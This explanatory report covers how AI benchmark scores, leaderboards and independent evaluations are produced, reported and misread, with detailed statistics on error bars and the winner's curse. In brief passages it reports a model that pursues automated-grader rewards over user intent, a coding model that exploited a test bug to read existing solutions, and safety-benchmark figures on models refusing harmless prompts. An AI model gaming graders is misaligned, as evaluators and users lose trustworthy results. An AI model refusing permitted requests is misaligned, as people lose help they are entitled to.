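# How benchmark results and third-party evaluations shape perceptions of AI labs and models

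## What benchmarks, leaderboards and independent evaluations report

Companies that build AI models publish test results with almost every release, and outside organisations publish their own. Many results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and many appear on leaderboards, which are public tables that rank models by score. Customers, journalists, investors and officials use these results to judge which model is most capable, and sometimes which model or company is safest. Most of the models are large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

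In July 2026 the South African technology site TechCentral (2026) used such tables to recommend models to ordinary readers for nine uses, from everyday chat to making music. For each use, it chose a public test or ranking and named a front-runner and a runner-up. For coding it chose Scale AI's run of SWE-bench Pro, a test in which models repair real software faults. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 59.1% of the tasks and Meta's Muse Spark 55%. For research it chose Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, on which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 46.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro 44.3%. TechCentral called both results statistical ties, meaning that the gap is too small to show which model is better, but it used an informal rule that counted models within a few points of each other as level.

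Even so, the article's summary table has a column for front-runners, which lists GPT-5.4 and Gemini with an asterisk for the tie, and TechCentral awards OpenAI the "verified crown" for coding. A reader who looks only at the table will still see a winner. The ranking also depended on which results TechCentral accepted. Anthropic had reported 80.3% for its new Claude Fable 5 on the same coding tasks, far above any score on Scale AI's leaderboard, but TechCentral excluded the figure because Anthropic had produced it with its own tooling. Including it would have put Claude Fable 5 first for coding. For web research, TechCentral found no independently run leaderboard, so it used the companies' own figures and labelled them as such.

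### Five kinds of result

The most familiar kind of evaluation is the fixed benchmark. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), following earlier work by Raji and colleagues, defines a benchmark as a combination of a dataset and a metric that represents a task or ability and that a research community has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. University groups, AI developers and testing companies all write benchmarks. The score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for instance, gives a model 66 tasks to carry out by typing commands into a computer, and a program checks whether each was done correctly. The score covers only those 66 tasks and counts a near miss the same as a disastrous error. It can also overstate the ability of a model whose training data contained the questions.

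A preference leaderboard ranks models by people's votes instead of by an answer key. Arena, a company that grew out of research at the University of California, Berkeley, runs the best-known one. It shows a visitor two anonymous answers to the same prompt, asks which is better, and turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In early July 2026, its text leaderboard had 7.15 million votes on 369 models. Scale AI runs a rival leaderboard, *SEAL Showdown*, which allows ties. In March 2026, an OpenAI model and a Google model were tied for first. These ratings measure which answers voters prefer, so an answer's accuracy affects them only as far as voters notice it.

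A composite index combines several benchmark scores into one number. The one that the press cites most in the examples below comes from Artificial Analysis, a testing company. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, at 25% each. Within knowledge work, a test of simulated office projects counts for 15% of the whole index and a test of reading long documents for 5%. These weights are a choice, and different ones could reorder models with similar scores. The index mostly covers text and English, and Artificial Analysis tests speech, visual reasoning and other languages separately. The company concedes that the index may not suit every use, but claims that no other measure is a more useful summary. The research institute Epoch AI publishes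 a second composite and gives a range with most scores. The original GPT-4, for example, scores 126.19, with a range of 120.78 to 130.06.

Rankings based on votes and composite scores can disagree without either being wrong. In October 2026, *La mejor inteligencia artificial no existe* ("The best artificial intelligence does not exist"), an article in the Mexican newspaper Crónica, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis index while Google's Gemini 4 Argon led Arena. The index ranks models by how well they complete difficult tasks, while Arena ranks them by which answers people prefer. Neither ranking accounts for price. The article noted that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol reached about 90% of Claude Opus 5.5's index score and cost roughly an eighth as much to test.

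In a third-party evaluation, a body other than the developer tests a model. Artificial Analysis loosely does this when it runs its index, but the term more often refers to a closer examination of one model by a government institute or specialist organisation, frequently before release. The result may be a score or a written finding about what the model did under stated conditions. Google DeepMind (2026) announced on 27 August that it was working with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and three other organisations to test a small Gemini model on confidential benchmarks. Cryptography keeps the questions secret so that nobody can use them to prepare a later model for the test. This kind of evaluation covers the version the evaluator received and the problems it looked for, and seldom compares rival companies' models.

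For a company scorecard, an outside group reads an AI developer's policies, commitments and disclosures and gives the developer a letter or number grade. The grade depends heavily on what the company has chosen to publish and does not measure how any one model behaves.

### From the test to the reader

The release of Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026 shows how an independent index becomes part of a lab's announcement. On 27 October Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its index, with two new benchmarks and three upgraded ones. The next day Google announced Carbon, which *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented as the company's strongest model. As is usual at a launch, Google published a table comparing the model's scores with those of its rivals. The table on Google DeepMind's website has 17 rows, with the new index at the top.

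| Test | Gemini 4 Carbon | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, v5.0 | 59 | 57 | 58 |
| SWE-sweep (coding) | 9.6% | 9.5% | 3.6% |
| FrontierSWE 2 (coding) | 61.2% | 65.5% | 62.3% |
| OSWorld-2.1 (operating a computer) | 81.5% | 80.9% | 87.2% |
| ExploitGym (exploiting software flaws) | 54.8% | 42.4% | 34.5% |

Google's table includes results where a rival is ahead, but only in two of its 17 rows. Developers also choose which models to compare, not just which tests to report. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) places Carbon behind models including Grok 4.7, Muse Wonder and Kimi K3.1 Pro on the simulated office projects that make up 15% of the index. Google's table does not include that test or any of those three models.

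The numbers in such a table can also come from different sources. For an earlier model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) explains that Google computed the Gemini scores on Humanity's Last Exam itself and took the results on another test, ARC-AGI-2, from the verified leaderboard of the organisation behind that test. Developers publish such details in the methodology notes or in the system card, their own report on a model's capabilities, risks and tests. Google calls this a model card, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* describes these documents as "simple, structured overviews" of a model's design and evaluation.

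Artificial Analysis ranked Carbon first with a score of 59, but added on its page that the model had the top score in four of the nine tests, did not lead in coding or knowledge work, and was not yet available to the public. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, left out much of this detail in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google’s new AI model*. He wrote that Carbon "ranks #1" and gave the score without the margin.

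News coverage treated Carbon's one-point lead in different ways. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) accurately described Carbon as "narrowly beating" Claude Opus 5.5. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* gave the rank but not the margin. The Czech business daily Hospodářské noviny ran *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* ("Google has the best AI in the world again"), although it also reported that the index had changed its method a day earlier and that Chinese open models had dropped by tens of per cent overnight. ETV Bharat's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Its Latest Powerful And Cybersecurity-Focused AI Model* (2026) concluded from the rank that Carbon is "faster, smarter, and more reliable" than its predecessor, but the index does not measure speed. By contrast, when an earlier version of the same index had three companies'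 models close together in January 2026, The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* ran under a headline about a three-way tie.

The Tom's Hardware headline also wrongly called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, that is, to state falsehoods as fact. Carbon had the best overall score, 54, on a test that combines knowledge with hallucination. On hallucination alone, Artificial Analysis ranked it second, at 11%, behind Google's own Gemini 4 Argon at 4%. Carbon scored higher on knowledge than Argon but also hallucinated more. The combined score hid this difference, and the headline reported Carbon's first place on the combined score as first place on hallucination.

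Most buyers could not get Gemini 4 Carbon when it topped the ranking on 28 October, because Google opened it first to selected cybersecurity defenders. Constantin (2026) mentioned this restriction in the headline, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the general release on 10 November. By late November, according to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index at its most expensive setting, and at the setting below that the leading models were tied at 62. Most buyers therefore had less than three weeks to buy Carbon while it was the top-ranked model.

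Professional users may be less easily swayed by benchmark scores. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 researchers, product staff and policy analysts and found that a low score could prevent a model's deployment, but a high score did not guarantee its use. Government officials sometimes have a more direct source than the press. For example, Google said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release testing programme.

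### Capability, model safety and company conduct

Coverage of Carbon mixed together three claims that need different evidence. The first is that the model can do more. The index and nearly all of Google's table, including the cybersecurity rows, are relevant to this claim. ExploitGym scores a model on turning software flaws into working attacks, so a high score indicates ability and, if anything, raises concern about misuse.

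Claims that a model behaves more safely need separate tests of what it does when somebody asks for something dangerous or when its instructions leave room for harm. Scale AI's *Fortress* is a fixed benchmark for this. Experts wrote prompts designed to extract help with weapons, terrorism or crime, and paired each with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. A panel of AI models judges how much usable help each response gives, which yields a risk score. A second score records how many of the harmless prompts the model refused, which matters because a model could look safe by refusing everything. Neither score measures how well the model writes software. Among the older models on the board, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a low risk score of about 13 but refused 21% of the harmless prompts, while DeepSeek R1 refused almost none of them and had a risk score of 74.

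A highly capable model can also behave badly in ordinary use. Thezvi judged OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra extremely intelligent but "pretty misaligned", prone to pursue whatever an automated grader would reward instead of what the user wanted. This is one commentator's opinion, which the model's position on a capability index could not confirm or refute.

Whether the company is more careful depends on what its people test before release, what they disclose and whom they let in to check. Google's staged rollout of Carbon and its part in the government programme are evidence on this point, but not evidence that Carbon refuses dangerous requests, because a cautious company can still release a model that misbehaves. Tom's Hardware covered the index rank, the hallucination score, a test of resistance to malicious instructions and the slow rollout in one article, then suggested that Google might sell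 its models as "the safest and least likely to hallucinate". A reader could easily take the first place on the index as support for all of it.

Two further questions apply to every kind of result. One is whether the measured difference is real, meaning that it would appear again if somebody repeated the test. The other is whether it changes what anyone thinks or does. The first has become more pressing as the leading models have drawn closer together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a shrinking gap at the top alongside growing doubts about the reliability of benchmarks. The two questions need separate answers. Carbon's one-point lead may be noise, but it produced headlines in several countries. Carbon trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro by 69 rating points on the office projects, and Tom's Hardware covered knowledge work in half a sentence.

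Shares in Google's parent company fell by nearly 10% in after-hours trading on the day Carbon took first place. The company had also published its quarterly earnings that day, with weak growth in search advertising, so the share price doesn't show how investors reacted to the ranking, or whether they noticed it.

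## How large a score difference must be to mean something

Gemini 4 Carbon led Claude Opus 5.5 by one point, but that lead might disappear on a second test with different tasks. A benchmark contains a limited number of tasks, and a model might have done slightly better or worse on others of the same kind. A benchmark score is therefore a sample average and, like an opinion poll result, has a margin of error.

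*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate that margin. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions. The aim is to estimate the average score a model would get on the whole pool. Standard statistics can show how far the model's average on the benchmark is likely to be from that score.

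The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this pool-wide average "generalized accuracy" and uses "benchmark accuracy" for the score on the benchmark's own questions. According to NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because only generalized accuracy carries uncertainty from the choice of questions. Buyers usually need generalized accuracy, since they want a model for tasks outside the benchmark.

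### The margin around one score

Suppose two models, A and B, attempt the same 500 tasks, and a program marks each attempt right or wrong. Model A solves 396 (79.2%) and model B solves 392 (78.4%).

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score on an endless supply of similar tasks. For a share of tasks solved, the formula is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

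The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. For model A, this is √(0.792 × 0.208 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the margin for a 95% confidence interval. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Model A's score is therefore 79.2%, plus or minus 3.6 points, and model B's margin is the same.

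The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. On a short test like Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks, a model that solves 60% has a margin of about 12 points either way. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its results on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, at around 2–3%, which means a margin of 4 to 6 points.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

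Model A leads model B by 0.8 points. Someone who knew only the two scores and their standard errors would square the standard errors, add them and take the square root. This gives a standard error of 2.6 points for the gap, and a margin of error of 5.1 points.

That calculation ignores the fact that both models attempted the same tasks and tend to fail the same hard ones. Miller recommends a paired comparison, which cancels out this shared difficulty by subtracting one model's result from the other's on each task and then finding the standard error of those differences.

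Suppose that the 500 results break down like this:

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 369 | 27 |
| A fails | 23 | 81 |

The models' results differ on 50 of the 500 tasks, or 10%. A succeeds on 27 of those and B on 23, which puts A ahead by 0.8 points. Because this gap is so small, its standard error is almost exactly √(0.10 / 500), or 1.4 points. That gives a margin of about 2.8 points either way, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2.0 points in B's favour to 3.6 in A's. A would have had to win about 32 of the 50 tasks to show a lead that chance would rarely produce between equal models.

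Pairing narrows the margin more when models succeed and fail on the same tasks. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a short summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' question scores on popular benchmarks. The correlation between A and B is 0.7. If it were 0.3 with their totals unchanged, they would disagree on about 117 tasks, and the margin on the gap would be 4.2 points. A reader who has only the two totals cannot do the paired calculation and has to use the 5.1-point margin.

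Many readers instead check whether two error bars on a chart overlap, which can hide a real difference. The 95% intervals for A and B would separate only at a gap of about 7.2 points, but a paired comparison can detect a gap of 2.8. Suppose A had solved 412 tasks (82.4%) and won 35 of the 50 disputed ones. Its interval, 79.1% to 85.7%, would still overlap B's, 74.8% to 82.0%. But the paired gap would be 4.0 points, plus or minus 2.8, which rules out a tie at the usual 95% standard.

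Error bars that don't overlap can also mislead if they are too short. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, notes that AI companies often draw bars of one standard error either side of the score, frequently without a label. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of containing the true value, but people tend to read it as almost certain to contain it. For A and B, these bars would stop overlapping at a gap of 3.6 points, although a reader with only the totals would need a gap of 5.1 points for the difference to be meaningful.

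### Tasks that share a source

The formulas so far assume that each task is a separate draw from the pool. Many benchmarks break this assumption. Reading tests include several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. SWE-bench Verified, another software-repair test, takes its 500 tasks from just 12 code repositories.

Miller's correction is the clustered standard error. To calculate it, Miller takes every pair of tasks from the same source, multiplies the two tasks' differences from the average score, and adds up the products. Miller then divides that sum by n², adds the square of the ordinary standard error, and takes the square root of the total. When tasks from one source tend to go right or wrong together, most of the products are positive, which makes the clustered standard error larger than the ordinary one.

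If the 500 invented tasks came in 100 groups of five, and model A always passed or failed a whole group, A would have only 100 independent results. The margin on its score would be 8.0 points instead of 3.6. Real benchmarks usually fall between this extreme and full independence. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that accounting for clustering increased the standard error by 10% on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, and tripled it on DROP, which has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. The same correction can be made to the gap between two models by using their task-by-task differences instead of their scores.

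Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by repeatedly drawing 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a collection of school mathematics questions made by filling in templates many times over. A small model's score had a standard deviation across draws of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, the ordinary 95% intervals were about as wide as with 100, but they contained the model's score on the full collection only about half the time.

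The effect was milder on SWE-bench Verified, where tasks from the same repository have less in common. Choosing 40 tasks from two repositories gave a standard deviation of 9.0 points, against 7.1 for 40 tasks chosen at random. But results from so few repositories contain too little information to correct the margin of error. When Qiu resampled whole repositories, a method similar to clustered standard errors, the 95% intervals for the two-repository tests contained the true value only 53% of the time. Estimating the effect from other systems' past results on the same benchmark raised this to about 95%.

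### Running the same model again

A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Miller therefore splits the variance of a score (the square of its standard error) into a part from the choice of tasks and a part from randomness in the model's answers. Running every task K times and averaging the results divides the second part by K but doesn't change the first. In Miller's example, the model's chance of solving a task is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks. Compared with one run, two runs then cut the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs could cut it by more than two-thirds.

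Evaluators can also lower a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses its words. Miller advises against doing this merely to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour being tested and can increase the variance between tasks.

Setting a model's temperature to zero should in theory make it give the same answer every time, but it may not make benchmark results repeatable. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two temperature settings and two harnesses, the software that gives a model its prompts and tools during a test. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. The best and worst runs of the same combination were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points and was no smaller at temperature zero. In one case, two runs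 at temperature zero matched for the first 93 tokens, or fragments of text, then differed in a phrase about how to begin searching the code. One run went on to fix the fault, and the other put its change in the wrong place.

Models A and B have scores that vary less from run to run than those of most of these systems. If two models each had the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, randomness in their answers alone would make them disagree on at least 112 of the 500 tasks. The margin of error on the gap between their scores would then be at least 4.2 points, compared with 2.8 for Models A and B.

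Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median level of noise, an evaluator needs about nine runs of each system to detect a 2-point improvement reliably and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. These figures apply to repeated runs on the same 500 tasks. More runs would not show how the systems would do on other tasks, and on a small benchmark this uncertainty can be larger than the variation between runs. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning test with 37 questions, reports a standard deviation of 0.08 between runs on its scoring scale, but a standard error of 0.15 from the limited number of questions.

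On a single task, the noise between runs can exceed the difference between systems. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts late flights. They scored each result by the chance that the program would rank a late flight above an on-time one. Six pairings of agent and model each did the task 52 times. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 difference between the best and worst pairings' averages. Someone who compared two pairings on three runs each would have put the weaker one ahead between 28% and 44% of the time.

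Larger gaps persist when a test is repeated. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up existing software, reports three rounds for each of eight agents. Each agent's scores had a standard deviation between 0.6 and 3.9 points. Hy4-Preview, which averaged six points more than the runner-up, came first in every round, and the agents in second and last place also stayed the same. Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash, whose averages were less than a point apart, swapped third and fourth place.

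### How many tasks a small gap requires

An evaluator can work out in advance how many tasks a comparison needs. The answer depends on the smallest gap worth detecting and on the power of the test, which is its chance of detecting that gap if it exists. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, Miller's formula comes to:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the paired differences / gap²

For models A and B, the variance of the paired differences is about 0.10, the share of tasks on which they disagree. Detecting a true gap of one point, or 0.01, therefore takes 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.0001, or about 7,800 tasks. The number of tasks needed falls quickly as the gap grows and rises with the rate of disagreement. The right-hand column below uses the higher disagreement rate implied by the median run-to-run noise that Bjarnason and colleagues found.

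| True gap | Tasks needed if models disagree on 10% | Tasks needed if models disagree on 22.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,800 | 17,700 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 4,400 |
| 3 points | 870 | 2,000 |
| 5 points | 310 | 700 |

In a similar calculation with different assumptions, Miller finds that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. Collecting more answers per question can partly make up for having fewer questions. In another of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can detect a gap of about 13 points with one answer per question, and about 7.5 points with ten.

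With only 500 tasks, the comparison of A and B would detect a true gap of about 4 points 80% of the time, but it would detect a one-point advantage for A only about 11% of the time. A result of "no significant difference" is therefore likely whether the models are equal or A is one point better. Anthropic likewise says that on benchmarks with few questions, small differences "will likely go undetected".

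To show that two models are practically equal, an evaluator has to decide beforehand on the largest gap that would not matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit. If the limit were one point, the test would need more than 3,800 tasks to show that A and B were practically equal, even if their scores were identical. The existing result shows only that the test could not separate them. TechCentral's "statistical ties" don't meet this standard for equality either, because its informal rule did not depend on the number of tasks.

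All of this assumes that the two models were chosen before the results were known. Picking the highest of many scores favours lucky models, so it needs a further correction. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) proposes one method.

### When a benchmark is too small for the usual formula

The multiplier of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve. Under the central limit theorem (CLT), averages of many independent results approximately follow this curve. Miller relies on the theorem for benchmarks with many questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accept this for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but argue that the formula usually gives margins that are too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred. Many demanding tests are that small because expert-written tasks are expensive. MLE-bench, for example, has 75 machine-learning competitions.

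The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval can fail on a very small test. If a model solves 19 of 20 tasks, the formula gives an interval of about 85% to 105%, even though no model can solve more than 100% of the tasks. If the model solves all 20, the margin of error is zero, as if the result were certain.

To find out how often the intervals fail, Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests for which they knew the true score. They chose 100 true scores at random and generated 200 sets of results for each at four test sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They counted how often each type of interval contained the true score. At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was greater on smaller tests. The bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the observed results, also performed poorly. For small tests with related questions, Miller's clustered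 formula also fell short, as did the usual paired formula for comparing two models.

For a single score, the paper recommends either of two replacements. One is the Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions. The other is a Bayesian method that starts by treating every true score from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. If a model solves S of N tasks, this gives a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%. For 19 out of 20, both methods give about 76% to 99%. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian methods for comparing two models and for tests with related questions, because they found no ready-made conventional method that worked when such tests were small.

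The main simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian method because the true scores came from the same even spread that the method assumes. This almost guaranteed that its 95% intervals would contain the true score 95% of the time on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tested other spreads and found that the method's coverage was generally no lower than that of the usual formula. The Wilson interval, which doesn't assume any particular spread of true scores, also did well in the main simulations.

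The two sides disagree little on a benchmark of ordinary size. For model A's 396 out of 500, the usual interval is 75.6% to 82.8% and the Wilson interval is 75.4% to 82.5%. Bowyer and colleagues set no exact cut-off below which the usual formula becomes invalid. They argue for replacing it everywhere because the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large tests.

### What developers publish, and what an error bar leaves out

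Most readers never see a margin of error. Arawjo writes that AI companies often report bare averages, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind have recently included error bars in some results. The only report Arawjo had seen with clearly labelled 95% intervals was from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Academic practice is little better, since only 16% of 445 benchmark papers used any statistical test. Meta published intervals for its Llama 3 models in 2024, but Miller thinks those for reading tests were probably too narrow, because they didn't account for questions that share a passage.

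Outsiders often lack the information to supply what is missing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) checked about 50,000 published results for the basic details needed to repeat the test, and 96.5% lacked at least one. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside evaluator had published a result for the same model on the same benchmark. On average, the evaluators supplied 16.6% of the details and the developers supplied none.

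Error bars also rarely cover variation in training. Training the same model twice from different random starting points produces two slightly different models. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights and found that only four stated more than one training run. Language models classified the reports, so the count may be slightly off. A score from one training run is still good evidence about the released model, but weaker evidence that the company's new method caused the improvement.

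Other errors push a score in one direction and don't shrink with more tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI agents that answer questions, notes that its intervals exclude uncertainty about the grading. Even without that uncertainty, almost every ordering of the companies in one part of the audit was within the noise, so the paper doesn't rank them. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes a coding model, IQuest-Coder, that exploited a bug in a test to read existing solutions instead of working them out. Repeating that test would have produced the same inflated score with a normal-looking margin of error.

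The tasks may also be the wrong ones for the reader's purpose. The Decoder cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, probably the same one as Arawjo's, which found that nearly all the benchmarks had flaws in their definitions, choice of tasks or statistical analysis. All the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Python projects. Adding thousands more from the same projects would measure very precisely how well a model repairs them, but a company whose software is in Java would still not know which model to buy.

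## Why the top of a ranking is overstated and its order uncertain

Leaderboard readers usually look first at the top model. That model probably had good luck as well as ability, so its score is, on average, too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It was first documented in auctions for oil leases, where the highest bidder tended to be a company that had overestimated how much oil was there.

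Suppose ten models are equally good, and each would solve 79% of an endless supply of tasks. Each model takes its own 500-task test, so its score has a standard error of 1.8 points. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the centre, so the top score will average about 2.8 points too high. A leaderboard would typically show the top model at nearly 82% and the bottom model at about 76%, although all ten are equally good. With two models, the top score would average 1.0 point too high, and with 100 models it would average 4.5 points too high.

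Real leaderboards usually give every model the same tasks, which makes the excess smaller. As in a paired comparison, shared difficulty cancels out, and only the luck that models do not share affects who wins. If every pair of models has a correlation of ρ, the average excess in the example is 2.8 × √(1 − ρ) points. Anthropic reported correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 for leading models, which would reduce the excess to between 2.3 and 1.5 points.

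Real differences in ability reduce the excess too, because a model that is far better than its rivals will come first with or without luck. The winner's curse is therefore worst when many models are close in ability.

### Estimating the luck at each rank

*SOTA or Luck?*, by four business-school researchers, measures this effect at every place on a leaderboard, not just the first. The researchers define the bias at a given rank as:

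bias at rank k = average of (measured score of the model at rank k − that model's true score)

The average covers many hypothetical versions of the benchmark, each with different tasks of the same kind. Among equally good models, the bias is positive near the top of the ranking and negative near the bottom, where unlucky models end up.

Nobody knows the true scores, so the researchers estimate the bias with a form of bootstrap. For SWE-bench Verified, their program draws 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and ranks all the models on those tasks. It then subtracts the full-benchmark score of the first-place model in that ranking from the same model's score on the drawn tasks. It repeats this 5,000 times and averages the differences. Scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500, so the program multiplies the average by √(268/500), or 0.73. Each draw keeps every model's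 result on the chosen tasks, which preserves the correlation between models.

An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time. The researchers use fewer because the ordinary method works badly when models are tied. If two equally good models differ by four tasks on the real benchmark, a full-size draw gives too much weight to that accidental lead and underestimates the effect of luck. A smaller draw has more noise, so the two models swap places more often, as equally good models should. The researchers tested this on simulated benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew the true scores. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. Correcting the scores with the ordinary bootstrap left 0.46 points of that error, and using smaller draws left 0.21.

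The researchers use the same draws to measure how secure each model's place is. They count how often each model lands at each rank and put the results in a table called a rank probability matrix. From this they take a rank interval for each model, which covers the middle 80% of its ranks. They then work down the leaderboard, grouping models into tiers. A model joins the current tier if at least one rank falls within both its interval and the intervals of all the models already there. Otherwise, it starts a new tier.

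### What the correction does to real leaderboards

The researchers used a February 2026 copy of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, which has 173 entries, each a model with its harness. Two entries, both using Claude 4.5 Opus, tied for first at 79.2%. The correction lowers their scores by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, while the third-placed entry, which used ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code, came first in 26.4%. The leaders' rank intervals run from 1st to 6th, and those of the two entries tied for ninth run from 5th to 21st. Thirteen entries share the leading tier.

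During 2025, the top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times. The median rise was 0.8 points, the same as the gap between models A and B, and seven of the rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. The researchers conclude that a developer claiming a record should lead by more than the likely inflation. Their comparison is rough, because the correction comes from the 2026 leaderboard and each earlier record probably contained some luck as well. Several small rises can add up to real progress, but a single rise of this size is weak evidence that the new leader is better than the old one.

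The researchers applied the method to 14 benchmarks, six of which appear in the table. The correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven benchmarks. On 12 benchmarks, more than one model shared the leading tier.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected top score | Models in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
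| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| WildBench (user requests) | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |
| LiveBench, three categories pooled | 318 | 81 | 77.6% | 77.4% | 1 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |

The two largest corrections are on the benchmarks with only 50 tasks. WildBench has the smallest correction, but its top two models still share a tier, so an accurate top score does not guarantee a clear winner. Like the margin of error, the expected excess shrinks slowly as tasks are added. For SWE-bench Verified, the researchers estimate that reducing the excess to half a point would take about 2,500 tasks, and reducing it to a quarter of a point would take about 10,000.

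To check the correction on real data, they randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times. Each time, they ranked the models and calculated the corrections on one half, then scored the same models on the other half, which had played no part in choosing the winner. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. These errors are larger than on the full benchmarks because each half has fewer tasks.

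The improvement was uneven. On SWE-bench Verified, the winner's average error fell from 1.96 to 0.18 points, but on LiveBench's instruction-following tasks it fell only from 7.83 to 3.22. On Tau2 Telecom and the pooled LiveBench tasks, which had clear leaders and already had little error, the correction overshot and increased the average error. The correction also removes only the average effect of luck. In the simulations, the typical error in an individual winner's score fell from 1.97 to 1.55 points, so a corrected score still needs a margin of error.

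### How much depends on the assumptions

The method's mathematical guarantee assumes that models fall into tiers, with exactly equal ability within a tier and a clear gap between tiers. Real models rarely fit this pattern, and the researchers call it an idealisation. They tested the method by simulating two models on 500 tasks. With a true gap of half a point, the worse model won 43% of the time, and the correction reduced the average overstatement of the winner's score from 1.23 points to 0.22. With a true gap of ten points, the winner's score had almost no bias, but the method still subtracted about 0.18 points, slightly understating the leader's score.

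The method also assumes that tasks are independent, although SWE-bench Verified takes all its tasks from 12 repositories. The researchers repeated the analysis, allowing results on tasks from the same repository to be correlated. The correction at rank 1 barely changed, from 1.12 to 1.16 points. (The published 0.9 is an average over ranks 1 and 2, because the leaders are tied.) But the leading tier shrank from 13 entries to 4.

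A smaller tier is surprising, since related tasks usually add uncertainty. This may be partly because the repository analysis simulates a full 500-task benchmark, while the main analysis ranks models on 268 tasks, where scores are about 37% noisier. If so, the main analysis makes the order look less certain than it is whenever the models really differ. Twelve repositories are also too few for a reliable estimate, and the researchers treat the repository analysis as a stress test.

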